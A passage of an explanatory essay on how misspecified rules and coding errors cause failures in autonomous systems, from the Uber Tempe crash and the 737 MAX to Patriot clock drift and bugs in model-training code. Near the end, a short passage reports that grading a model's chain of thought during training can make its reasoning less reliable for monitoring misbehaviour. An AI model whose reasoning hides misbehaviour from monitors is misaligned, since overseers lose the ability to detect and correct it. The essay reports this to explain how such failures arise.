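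The rule received a stop signal, followed by a view with no officer and no traffic in it. It apparently treated the missing officer as a missing instruction and went back to the ordinary test of whether the way was clear. But a blocked view gives no evidence that the officer has changed his mind. Suppose officers change their instructions at random moments, every 30 seconds on average. The probability that an instruction still holds after t seconds out of sight is

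P = e^(−t/30)

which is 90% after 3 seconds and 37% after 30. The cross traffic that blocked the view was itself a sign that the officer was still holding the robotaxi's lane.

A correct rule would store the instruction and keep the car obeying it until something ended it, such as a new signal or the officer's visible departure. It would also need a fallback for when neither was detected, because the car would otherwise block the road if the officer walked off unseen without waving it on. The specification would have to state how long the car should wait, and whether it should creep forward for a better view or ask a person for help.

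### The Uber crash in Tempe

Lost memory also contributed to the death of Elaine Herzberg. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck her as she pushed her bicycle across a street-lit road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and a safety operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

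The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 45 mph (20 m/s) and she was about 100 metres away. The road was dry, and the example car earlier needed 25 metres to stop from that speed on a dry road. The table combines the NTSB's timings with those in *Blind Spot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What the car did |
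|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | Did not brake for her |
| 5.6 to 1.5 | An unknown object, a vehicle or a bicycle, changing repeatedly | Did not brake for her |
| 1.5 | A stationary object partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | A moving bicycle on a collision course | Dropped the plan and held back from braking |
| 0.2 | The same | Alerted the operator and began a gentle slowdown |

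Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Suppose a person is 8 metres from the car's lane and walks towards it at 1.5 m/s. Half a second later she is 7.25 metres away. From these two positions, the software can calculate her speed and predict that she will reach the lane in just under five seconds. If it relabels her between the two measurements and discards the first, it can't calculate her speed, so it treats her as standing still 7.25 metres from the lane, where she is no hazard. Repeated relabelling can therefore make the software miss steady movement even when it measures every position correctly. The software should have kept the earlier positions when the label changed, because a person mistaken for a bicycle is still in the same place and moving the same way.

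The labels also mattered because the software predicted where an object would go partly from how it had classified the object, and its designers had made no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The assumption that pedestrians would use crosswalks was easy to check on this road. The city of Tempe counted 66 pedestrians on a stretch of about 500 feet one day in June 2018, although a nearby concert had probably raised the number. A brick pattern on the central median also looked like a footpath leading to the spot where Herzberg crossed.

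The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but its braking rule delayed any response for one second while it checked the hazard. Uber had introduced this delay to prevent violent reactions to false alarms. *Blind Spot* adds that the developers had disabled emergency braking and steering because these behaved erratically. If the car could not avoid a collision within its normal braking limits, the design did not allow emergency braking just to soften the impact.

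A rough calculation shows how much that last condition affected the impact speed. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 21 metres away and moving at 40 mph (17.9 m/s). Had the brakes delivered a steady 6 m/s² from then on, the square of its speed would have fallen from 320 to 320 − 2 × 6 × 21 = 68, so the car would have hit her at about 8 m/s (18 mph) instead of 39 mph. Real brakes take a moment to build up force, so the actual reduction would have been smaller, but earlier braking would also have given her more time to get clear. The rule ignored the benefit of slowing down before a collision that braking couldn't prevent. A correct rule would have compared the impact speeds with and without braking and weighed the difference against the risk of a false alarm.

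The design relied on the operator to handle such emergencies. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down about 6 seconds before the impact, then looked up about 1 second before it. NTSB investigators concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force, and they named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. But they also described prolonged distraction as a typical effect of supervising automation. Uber had cut its crews from two operators to one less than five months earlier, according to Fortune (2019), and its system switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking. Uber had therefore made the design more dependent on an alert operator while making it less likely that the operator would be alert.

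Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact. This is the company's own claim about a crash it had already studied in detail. If the claim is right, better rules and classification could have prevented the death with the information available that night.

### MCAS and the pilot its designers assumed

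Relying on a person to catch software mistakes also contributed to two airliner crashes. Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which made the nose tend to rise in some steep manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. MCAS acted only when the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was too high.

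The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. In October 2018, on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta, the sensor in use read about 21 degrees too high. In its 2019 final report on the crash, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee traced the error to a faulty calibration during a repair. Given the false reading, MCAS worked as designed and moved the stabiliser to push the nose down. The captain used the trim switches on his control column to move it back. Five seconds after he released them, the sensor still showed the same high angle, and MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

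This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Each activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. If a pilot reverses only 1.5 degrees each time, the stabiliser ends up 4 degrees further nose-down after four activations, despite the pilot responding every time. In its safety analysis, Boeing had treated repeated activations as no worse than a single one because it assumed that the crew would fully reverse each one.

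Boeing had also changed the rule during development without rethinking the assumptions behind it. According to the final report of the US House transportation committee (2020), MCAS was first designed for high-speed manoeuvres and activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high. When Boeing extended it to low speeds, where g-forces stay modest, it dropped the g-force condition. It also raised the limit for each activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, so a single faulty sensor could now trigger a much stronger response.

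Boeing also assumed that a crew would recognise unwanted stabiliser movement and begin to counter it within about four seconds. The House committee found that in one of Boeing's own simulator sessions, a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds and judged the outcome catastrophic. In safety recommendations from September 2019, the NTSB pointed out that in the tests used to support the assumption, Boeing had moved the stabiliser in the simulator without reproducing the sensor fault that would cause the movement. The pilots in those tests therefore didn't face the vibrating control column and the conflicting speed and altitude warnings that a false angle reading also sets off. The Lion Air crew faced all of these, and their manuals did not mention MCAS.

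The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set out the corrected rule in 2020, when it allowed the MAX to fly again. The new software compares both sensors and disables MCAS if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS now acts only once for each high-angle event and always leaves the pilots enough control to pull the nose up with the column alone. The comparison can't identify which sensor is wrong, but it doesn't have to, because in normal flight the aircraft is safer without MCAS than with a false correction.

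### Bug or limit of the design

The code in MCAS followed its specification, so under the definitions used here its fault was misspecification, not a coding error. The Waymo cases probably belong in the same category, although the company has published too little to rule out coding errors. US recall forms call both kinds of fault a "defect". Waymo uses milder terms. Its spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times, in *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, that the company had found "an area of improvement" in how its cars handle flooded lanes on faster roads. The company called its November 2026 recalls, one of which covered the hand-signal fault, "standard steps" in refining its technology, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*.

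No designer can list every situation on a public road, and some behaviour reflects a limit that the designers knew about and accepted. The NTSB described Uber's system as developmental, with failures to be expected. But a maker that knows about a limit must keep the system away from situations it can't handle or provide another layer of protection. Waymo reported that its car in Austin was within its operational design domain, so it can't treat that crash as use outside the intended conditions. Sensor limits also don't explain why a car would detect a flood and drive into it.

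Waymo also argues that its cars are much safer than human drivers overall. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports the company's claim of 95% fewer serious crashes. Waymo also told the Los Angeles Times that over 170 million driverless miles its cars were 13 times safer in crashes involving pedestrians. Independent research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body funded by insurers, also found a lower crash rate. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same four cities. Waymo's rate of crashes that a person would typically report to the police was 68% lower. By city, the rate ranged from 76% lower in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

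These figures help in judging whether the cars should be on the road at all, but they are of little use for judging any particular rule. The 68% reduction comes from comparing 64 Waymo crashes with the roughly 200 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. A faulty rule that caused one extra crash every 10 million miles would add five crashes and lower the reduction only to about 66%. The fleet would still do well compared with average human drivers, but it would be biased relative to the standard that a car should stay put when an officer tells it to.

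Repairing a wrong rule differs from repairing a coding error. Existing tests can confirm that a coding error has been fixed. When the rule is wrong, somebody must first settle what the new rule is, and tests derived from the old one will fail a correct program. AutoSpies attributes part of the delay in the hand-signal recall to discussions between Waymo and the regulator about how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo began sending out new software in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November.

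Restricting where the system operates is much faster. On the day of the San Antonio flood, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. This reduced the danger at once but did not correct how the cars respond to water, so the protection depends on predicting where the water will be. The full remedy was still under development when NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the recall.

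Relying on operators to compensate for a faulty rule can be fatal. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots of the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes cutting its electric power. Boeing also began work on new software, but the aircraft kept flying with the old rule. In March 2019 a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 suddenly read about 75 degrees while the one on the other side read about 15, and MCAS pushed the nose down. The crew cut the power, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual trim wheel far enough. They restored the power, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

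## Coding errors in control and planning software

The 737 MAX code correctly implemented a flawed rule. Programmers can also make mistakes when coding a sound rule, and the resulting errors are usually systematic. A missing correction shifts a vehicle to one side, a unit mistake multiplies its speed or steering, a reversed sign drives it away from its target, and an outdated measurement makes every response late.

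### Offsets and reversed signs

A feedback controller subtracts a measurement y from a target r and acts on the difference, e = r − y. A common design is

u = K₁e + K₂∫e dt

where u is the command, such as a steering angle, and K₁ and K₂ are fixed numbers called gains. The integral term adds up past errors, so it keeps growing while any error remains. In a steady crosswind, the K₁ term alone would leave a car slightly downwind of its lane centre, and the integral term steers it back.

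Suppose the camera that measures the car's position sits 0.2 m to the left of the car's centreline, and the program leaves out the correction. The measurement is then y = x + b, where x is the true position and b = 0.2 m. Once the car has settled, the command no longer changes, so the integral no longer changes either, which is possible only if e = 0. Therefore

x + b = r, and so x = r − b

The car drives 0.2 m to the right of centre for the whole trip. Raising the gains only makes it reach that position sooner. The integral term cannot correct the offset because it acts on the measured error, which is zero, and an engineer reading the logs would see perfect lane keeping. To detect the offset, the engineer needs a second measurement that doesn't share it, such as one made with a tape measure.

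A reversed sign does more damage. Take a simplified lane controller that removes a fraction k of the error at each step:

eₙ₊₁ = (1 − k)eₙ

With k = 0.2, an error of half a metre shrinks to about 5 cm in ten steps. If the programmer subtracts in the wrong order, the car steers away from the centre and each step multiplies the error by 1 + k, so half a metre grows to 3.1 m in the same ten steps. Even an error of 1 cm passes 1.75 m, half the width of a typical lane, after 29 steps, or about three seconds at ten steps a second. Real steering has a limit that stops the exponential growth, but by then the car has left the lane.

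A sign error that affects every command should be obvious the first time the controller runs, but one that appears only in some situations lasts longer. Suppose a robot faces a compass heading of 359° and should turn to 1°. Plain subtraction gives 1 − 359 = −358, so the robot turns left through almost a full circle instead of 2° to the right. The same code works for any turn of less than 180° that doesn't cross north. Correct code adds or subtracts 360° until the difference lies between −180° and 180°.

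### Units and coordinate frames

Unit mistakes multiply a quantity by a constant. If a controller measures the true value x as y = cx, it settles where y equals the target r, so x = r/c. For example, if a cruise control misreads a speed in miles per hour as kilometres per hour, c is 0.621, and a driver who sets 100 km/h travels at 161 km/h.

The constant also multiplies the gain, which can make the controller unstable. In the lane controller model, any k above 2 is unstable. If a program passes an angle in degrees to a routine written for radians, the number is 57.3 times too large, and k rises from 0.2 to about 11.5. The factor 1 − k becomes about −10.5, so each correction overshoots to the other side and leaves an error about ten times as large. The car would swing between the limits of its steering.

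NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter to a unit error in September 1999, as the agency's investigation board reported that November. The orbiter controlled its orientation with spinning wheels and sometimes fired small thrusters to slow them down. Each firing also nudged the spacecraft off course. A program on the ground calculated the impulse of each firing and passed the result to the navigation software in a file. The interface specification required newton-seconds, but the program wrote pound-force seconds. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software underestimated every nudge by that factor.

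Radio tracking from Earth didn't save the mission, because it measures speed along the line of sight much better than speed across it, and the thrusters pushed mainly across it. The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators had expected, because sunlight pressed unevenly on the orbiter's lopsided solar array. Ignoring gravity, even a velocity error of 1 millimetre per second grows into a position error of 8.6 km over 100 days. The navigators had planned for the orbiter to pass 226 km above Mars, but the board calculated that it came in at about 57 km, below the 80 km that the board considered survivable.

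People on Earth planned the orbiter's course corrections, but an autonomous navigation program on board would have made the same mistake if it had read the same file.

Coordinate frames cause a less familiar kind of mismatch. A car's sensors measure positions relative to the car, while its planner usually works on a fixed map. To convert between them, the program has to rotate each position by the car's heading θ and then add the car's own position. If it leaves out the rotation, an obstacle at distance d appears in the wrong place by

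2d sin(θ/2)

For an obstacle 20 m ahead, the position error is zero when the car points along the map's axis, 1.7 m at 5° and 28 m at 90°. A developer who tests on a straight road aligned with the map would not see the error.

Coordinate frames can also differ in which direction is positive. Robotics software usually measures height upwards, but many aircraft systems measure it downwards. A missing minus sign then turns a command to climb 5 m into a command to descend 5 m.

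### Numbers that don't fit

In the overflow example at the start, a number too large for its 16-bit variable wrapped round to a negative value. On the Ariane 5 rocket's first flight, on 4 June 1996, a number exceeded the same limit but caused an error instead. The inquiry board, which reported that July, traced the failure to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. Its software tried to convert a 64-bit floating-point number related to horizontal velocity into a signed 16-bit integer. The number was too large, so the processor raised an error and the unit shut down. An identical backup had already failed for the same reason.

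The failed unit then sent a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer misread as flight data showing that the rocket was badly off course. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20° to the oncoming air and broke up about 40 seconds into the flight sequence.

The engineers had taken the code from Ariane 4, which gains horizontal speed more slowly early in its flight, so the number had always fitted. They had identified seven conversions that could overflow but protected only four, to limit the load on the processor. They assumed that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the other three in range. After lift-off, Ariane 5 didn't need the calculation that failed.

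The board blamed "specification and design errors", so Ariane is an awkward example of a coding error. The unprotected conversion was deliberate and was safe for the rocket it was written for. The requirements for the reused unit did not include Ariane 5's trajectory, so a programmer checking the code against them would have had no reason to object. But ordinary overflow bugs cause failures through the same mechanism. The main computer also treated a diagnostic message as flight data, a separate fault that any shutdown of the unit could have exposed.

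### The Patriot's clock

Rounding errors are tiny, but a program that repeats one millions of times can accumulate a large error. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air-defence battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates government programmes for Congress, explained the failure in a February 1992 report.

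The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second since start-up. The count was a whole number and therefore exact. To predict a missile's position, however, the program needed the time in seconds, so it multiplied the count by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 has no exact form, just as a third has none in decimal:

0.1 = 0.0001100110011001100…

The computer's 24-bit registers cut this expansion short. GAO's figures match a cut after 23 binary places. Since 0.1 × 2²³ is 838,860.8, the computer in effect stored 838,860/2²³, which is too small by

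0.8/2²³ ≈ 0.0000000954

The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3,600,000 tenths of a second, so its calculated time was behind by

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 s

After detecting a possible missile, the radar looked for it again in a small region called the range gate, which the program placed using the missile's speed and the time. If the radar found nothing there, the system dropped the target. A timing error moves the gate by the error multiplied by the missile's speed. GAO's report lists the shift for different running times:

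| Hours running | Clock error (s) | Shift in range gate (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

GAO estimated that the target would fall outside the gate after about 20 hours. Its distances imply a missile speed of about 2,000 m/s. Other accounts use 1,676 m/s, which would give a shift of 575 m at 100 hours, still enough to put the target well outside the gate.

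Rounding to the nearest value would have stored 838,861/2²³ and made the error a quarter as large, in the opposite direction. The shift at 100 hours would then have been about 172 m, still past GAO's limit. Counting in eighths of a second would have removed the error, because binary can represent an eighth exactly.

The mathematician Robert Skeel, writing in *SIAM News* later in 1992, attributed the failure to a more accurate time conversion that programmers had introduced in only some parts of the code. To predict where a missile will be, a program needs only the time between two radar detections. If both times are 0.343 s behind, the difference between them is still almost exactly right. After the partial update, however, the program subtracted a time with the error from one without it, so the full 0.343 s remained. If Skeel is right, the incomplete improvement did more harm than the original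 truncation.

### Old data

Even an exact measurement becomes wrong if the software uses it too late. If a car approaches an obstacle at a closing speed v and its distance reading is τ seconds old, the true gap is vτ shorter than the reading. At 20 m/s, a delay of 0.1 s makes the reading 2 m too long.

The car from the earlier example needs 25 m to stop from that speed on a dry road. With the old reading, the car starts braking when the true gap is 23 m and hits the obstacle at √(400 − 2 × 8 × 23) = 5.7 m/s, or 20 km/h. Averaging several readings can increase the error, because the average includes older readings.

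Delay also makes feedback overcorrect, because the controller keeps steering against an error that has already gone. For a simple controller that reduces its error at a rate k per second, the limit is

kτ < π/2

With k = 2, a delay above about 0.79 s produces growing swings from side to side, although every line of the control law is correct.

Programmers guard against old data by timestamping each message and discarding any that exceed an age limit. This check can itself have bugs. Chen, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems*, show a repair from Autoware, an open-source driving system, that changed one variable name. The program held two sets of signals, one from the car's own perception software and one from an external source. Before the repair, it correctly detected when the perception message was too old but then deleted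 the external signals and kept the stale ones.

### Configuration values

Many of the numbers in a control program describe the machine it controls, such as its wheel size, weight and sensor positions. Developers usually keep these numbers in separate files so that the same code can run on different vehicles. A wrong entry in one of these files has the same effect as an arithmetic error in the code, but a programmer could read the whole program without finding a mistake.

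A program may calculate a car's speed by multiplying a wheel's rotation rate by its radius. If it reads a radius of 0.30 m from a file but the fitted wheels measure 0.33 m, it calculates 20 m/s when the car is travelling at 22 m/s. At a braking deceleration of 8 m/s², the program then allows 25 m for stopping, but the car needs about 30 m.

The risk rises with the number of machines the software supports. Openpilot is an open-source driver-assistance program that runs on many car models. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) reports the results of Tang and colleagues, who collected 235 Openpilot bugs. The largest group, at 31.5%, concerned the interface with different car models, ahead of planning and control at 26%. Not all of these interface bugs are wrong configuration values, but like those errors, they arise when code that works on one car runs on another with different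 properties.

### How common each kind is

Famous accidents show what a coding error can do, but not how often programmers make one. To estimate how common these errors are, researchers study the public records of open-source projects, where developers discuss bugs and publish fixes. The results are informative about software bugs in general but provide little information about errors in units, signs and coordinate frames.

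*A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (Garcia, Feng and colleagues, 2020) is the most influential count of bugs in driving software. It covers two driving systems, Autoware and Baidu's Apollo. The researchers searched accepted code changes up to July 2019 for words such as "fix", "bug" and "incorrect", and two of them classified each change independently. They found 499 bugs and sorted them into 13 root causes and 20 symptoms. For 140 of the bugs, the symptom directly affected driving, for example speed, lane position or turning. The study cross-tabulates causes and symptoms, so these 140 can be compared with the whole set. In the table, the two classes for misused interfaces appear together.

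| Root cause | All 499 bugs | The 140 driving bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm implemented incorrectly | 139 (27.9%) | 70 (50.0%) |
| Build, installation or compatibility settings | 136 (27.3%) | 5 (3.6%) |
| Documentation | 49 (9.8%) | 0 |
| Wrong assignment or starting value | 47 (9.4%) | 17 (12.1%) |
| Wrong condition | 30 (6.0%) | 17 (12.1%) |
| Wrong numerical calculation or value | 29 (5.8%) | 14 (10.0%) |
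| Missing condition check | 20 (4.0%) | 9 (6.4%) |
| Memory | 15 (3.0%) | 1 (0.7%) |
| Misused interface | 11 (2.2%) | 1 (0.7%) |
| Data structure or type conversion | 10 (2.0%) | 5 (3.6%) |
| Concurrency | 6 (1.2%) | 1 (0.7%) |
| Other | 7 (1.4%) | 0 |

Configuration errors are one of the two largest categories overall, but the second column shows that very few of them affect driving. In this study, "configuration" mostly means the settings for building and installing the software, and a car can't drive at all if its software won't install. Numerical errors are uncommon overall, but nearly half of them disturbed the driving. Memory and concurrency errors, a common worry in most fields of programming, account for 2 of the 140 bugs.

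The planning software contained 135 of the bugs and the control software only 4. Planning is a much bigger job with many more special cases, so this doesn't mean that control code is safer per line.

None of the 13 causes corresponds to a unit, frame or sign error. A missing minus sign could count as a numerical mistake, a wrong assignment or part of an incorrect algorithm. The algorithm class is particularly uninformative because it includes any bug that could not be fixed by correcting a single other cause, and its fixes averaged 104 lines. The table therefore gives only a rough idea of how common the errors described above are.

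Chen and colleagues returned to the same two projects with records up to November 2023. They included only repairs that changed a single file, 338 in Apollo and 993 in Autoware. About two-thirds involved incorrect algorithms (the paper gives the count as both 877 and 887). This is more than double the share in 2020, but it doesn't show that the software had deteriorated, because the selection was different and three-quarters of the sample came from Autoware, whose developers work heavily on planning.

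They also classified the repairs by what they changed. Path planning accounted for 22.9%, data passing between parts of the program for 13.6%, integration between modules for 6.5%, real-time data handling for 1.2%, and concurrency control for 0.3%. The last two figures undercount timing errors, because the bug that kept stale signals and deleted the good ones appears under "environmental adaptability".

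For robots other than cars, Timperley, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2024) assembled 221 bugs in *ROBUST*, drawn from seven projects that use the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used set of building blocks for robot software. They chose systems that members of the team knew well, including a mobile base, industrial arms and a service robot, so the set is varied but not a random sample. One of the seven projects is a library that only tracks coordinate frames and converts between them. It supplied 42 of the bugs, second only to the 57 from the mobile base. Some of the 42 will be ordinary programming mistakes, but converting between frames clearly gives programmers many chances to make errors.

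Timperley and colleagues also found that failures typically spread across several components, while the repair usually changed a few lines in one file. This makes the original mistake hard to find. Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* that each module in a driving system may run hundreds or thousands of times in a single test, and its output affects what the sensors measure next. A wrong steering command soon produces an unusual view of the road, which may lead an engineer to investigate the perception software.

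Other errors involve software dependencies rather than motion. *The Forgotten Case of the Dependency Bugs* (2020) estimates that missing or incompatible packages cause up to 15% of reported ROS bugs, which is consistent with the many build problems in Apollo and Autoware.

The closest match to the errors in this section comes from drones. In 2021 Dinghua Wang, Shuqing Li and colleagues studied 569 bugs in PX4 and ArduPilot, the two main open-source autopilots, and identified eight types specific to drones: limits, mathematics, inconsistency, priority, parameters, hardware support, correction and initialisation. Several of these resemble the errors described above because an autopilot also has to keep its numbers in range, calculate angles correctly and use parameters that suit the aircraft. Zampetti et al. (2022), in *Empirical characterization of software bugs*, extended Garcia's work to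 other machines that combine software with physical parts because, they point out, general lists of software faults may miss those that involve failing sensors or the connections to them.

### What open-source records leave out

Garcia and colleagues justify studying Apollo and Autoware by noting that large companies and government bodies use them. This makes the findings relevant to commercial vehicles, but the proportions of different bugs may not carry over. A robotaxi company controls its own hardware and installs its own software, so it probably has fewer build and compatibility problems. It also tests before release, and outsiders see only the bugs that testing misses and that later cause an accident or a recall.

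The records also depend on what developers look for. Apollo had 100 of the 140 driving bugs and Autoware had 40, but Garcia and colleagues warn that Apollo's developers may have focused more on finding them. Bug counts are also a poor measure of danger. Only 5 of the 499 reports explicitly described a safety or security problem, although a fault in speed control could hurt someone. None of these studies measures how often a bug occurs per mile driven, which a regulator would want to know.

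Direct evidence from commercial vehicles is scarce. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers investigate failures at Volvo, which operates driverless trucks at customer sites in Europe. According to the paper, an apparent problem in the driving software may come from sensors, delays between modules or bad configuration values, so the kinds of error familiar from public projects also concern a commercial operator. But the study used only 12 incidents to test an AI system for diagnosing failures. That is too few to reliably estimate what share of failures each cause accounts for.

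Their test also shows how hard it is to assign a cause. Two Volvo experts, who knew how each bug had been repaired, judged the AI system's three best explanations for each incident. One expert accepted at least one explanation in 9 cases and the other in only 4. Researchers who classify bugs from short public discussions may be similarly unsure of the cause, although Chen and colleagues report strong agreement between their two raters.

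Surveys of developers can cover projects whose code is private. Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues (2025), in *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*, ran an anonymous survey whose largest group of respondents worked in the space industry. Of the 32 who answered a question about bugs specific to autonomous functions, nine (28%) had found some, 47% had not, and 25% chose "not applicable". The 28% is the share of respondents who had found at least one such bug, so it can't be compared with the percentages from Apollo and Autoware. Some of those who said no may have had little chance to find any, since only 56% of respondents to a related question said their project specifically checked its autonomous functions.

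A quarter of respondents reported bugs caused by reusing software, as happened with Ariane 5. These bugs included version conflicts and unintended effects of adapting old code, but only 19% of respondents said they specifically checked the parts they reused. The survey ran from April to June 2019 but was published in 2025. Most of the autonomous components it covered used hand-written rules, planners and statistical filters, and only 12% used machine learning.

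## Bugs in the code that trains and runs learned models

When a machine's behaviour is learned, bugs can also occur in the program that trains the model and the program that runs it. Many of these bugs are silent, meaning they worsen results without causing a crash or an error message.

### Why a learner adapts to a bug

A model is a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. The training program runs the model on a batch of examples and computes a loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are. It then works out the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each parameter, and takes a small step:

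θ ← θ − η∇L

Here θ stands for the parameters, η for the step size and ∇L for the gradient of the loss. The procedure does not check that L is the loss the developers intended. If a bug replaces L with another quantity, the program reduces that quantity instead. The reported loss still falls, and training still ends with a model that works to some degree.

Some bugs do no harm because training compensates for them. Suppose the correct output is always twice the input, and the model is a single weight w that multiplies the input. If a bug halves every input before it reaches the model, training settles on w = 4 instead of 2, and the outputs are correct. A hand-written controller with the same bug would always output half the correct value. The learned model gives wrong outputs only if the program that later runs it doesn't halve the inputs, in which case every output is twice the correct value.

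Training can't compensate for a bug in the objective, because it adjusts the model only to fit that objective. It also can't compensate for a difference that appears only after training ends. Most of the cases below involve one of these two problems.

Engineers also find these bugs hard to notice, because nobody knows in advance what score a new model should reach. A programmer testing the braking formula, by contrast, knows that an input of 20 m/s should give 25 m. Two correct training runs that start from different random numbers will end with different scores, so a bug that lowers the score by two percentage points looks like bad luck or a poor choice of settings.

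### A reward with the wrong sign

Researchers at OpenAI reversed a reward by accident while training a language model to continue texts in ways that people would rate highly. They describe the mistake in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Their training reward had two parts:

R = r − βD

The first part, r, is the rating a reward model predicts. D measures how far the text has drifted from what the original model would have written, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting. This penalty keeps the output fluent.

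While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that flipped the signs of both the reward and the drift penalty. Flipping the reward alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but with both flipped, the model was optimised for bad ratings while still writing natural English. The table uses invented scores and β = 0.1 to show how the two reversals could have this effect.

| Continuation | r | D | Correct reward, r − βD | Whole reward negated, −r + βD | Penalty flipped as well, −r − βD |
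|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent and well liked | 3 | 5 | 2.5 | −2.5 | −3.5 |
| Fluent and disliked | −3 | 5 | −3.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 60 | −6 | 6 | −6 |

Negating the whole reward makes gibberish the highest-scoring output, which anyone reading it would notice. With both reversals, the highest-scoring output is fluent text that people dislike.

The instructions told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. Because the bug made the model favor text with low ratings, the model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it had finished. They later suggested that any rater should be able to halt training, as a worker on a Toyota assembly line can stop the line by pulling a cord. They reported no measurements of the effect.

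The reversed sign in the lane controller sent the car out of its lane within seconds, but here the same kind of mistake produced a model that worked competently towards the wrong goal. Unlike the cases of flawed rewards discussed earlier, the designers had specified the right reward, but the program computed a different one.

A reward program can also grade text that it was not meant to grade. Many recent language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. If the reward depends on the reasoning, training favours reasoning that scores well, which may make it less reliable as evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI has disclosed that it accidentally graded the chains of thought of several models in its GPT-5 series during reinforcement learning, including GPT-5.4 mini but not GPT-5.5. It found no clear loss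 in how well people can monitor the reasoning, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It expects that enough training pressure of this kind would eventually make the reasoning harder to monitor.

### An average of averages

An averaging mistake affected many programs used to train language models. These models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The loss on a token is low when the model gives that token a high probability, and the loss for a batch should be the average over all its tokens.

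Large batches need more memory than many processors have. Gradient accumulation avoids the problem by processing a batch in pieces, adding up the gradients and updating the parameters only at the end. For example, four pieces of 8 texts act as one batch of 32 in *Gradient accumulation*, a documentation page from Hugging Face, the company behind the widely used Transformers library. The update should be the same as if the program had processed all 32 texts at once.

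For G pieces, where piece g has a total loss L_g and contains m_g tokens, the correct average is

(L₁ + L₂ + … + L_G) / (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_G)

The libraries instead computed the mean loss of each piece and then averaged the means:

(1/G) × (L₁/m₁ + L₂/m₂ + … + L_G/m_G)

Take two pieces with one text each. The first text has 100 tokens and a mean loss of 2.0, and the second has 900 tokens and a mean loss of 1.0. The correct average is

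(100 × 2.0 + 900 × 1.0) / 1,000 = 1.1

but the average of the two means is 1.5. In the correct version, every token has a weight of 1/1,000. In the faulty version, a token in the short text has a weight of ½ × 1/100 = 1/200, which is five times too much, and a token in the long text has a weight of 1/1,800, which is little more than half of what it should be. In general, the error multiplies a token's weight by the average number of tokens per piece divided by the number in its own piece. A model trained this way learns too much from short texts and too little from long ones.

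The two formulas agree when all the pieces have the same number of tokens, so a test on texts of equal length would not reveal the bug. Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), a post from a company that makes training software, credits the researcher Zhaofeng with finding the problem in 2021 and Benjamin Marie with rediscovering it in October 2024. Switching to more precise numbers had not removed the discrepancy, which was evidence against a popular explanation in the meantime, that rounding errors built up as the program added the gradients. When Unsloth removed the division by the number of tokens, the loss curves for all the ways of splitting the batch coincided, which identified the division as the cause.

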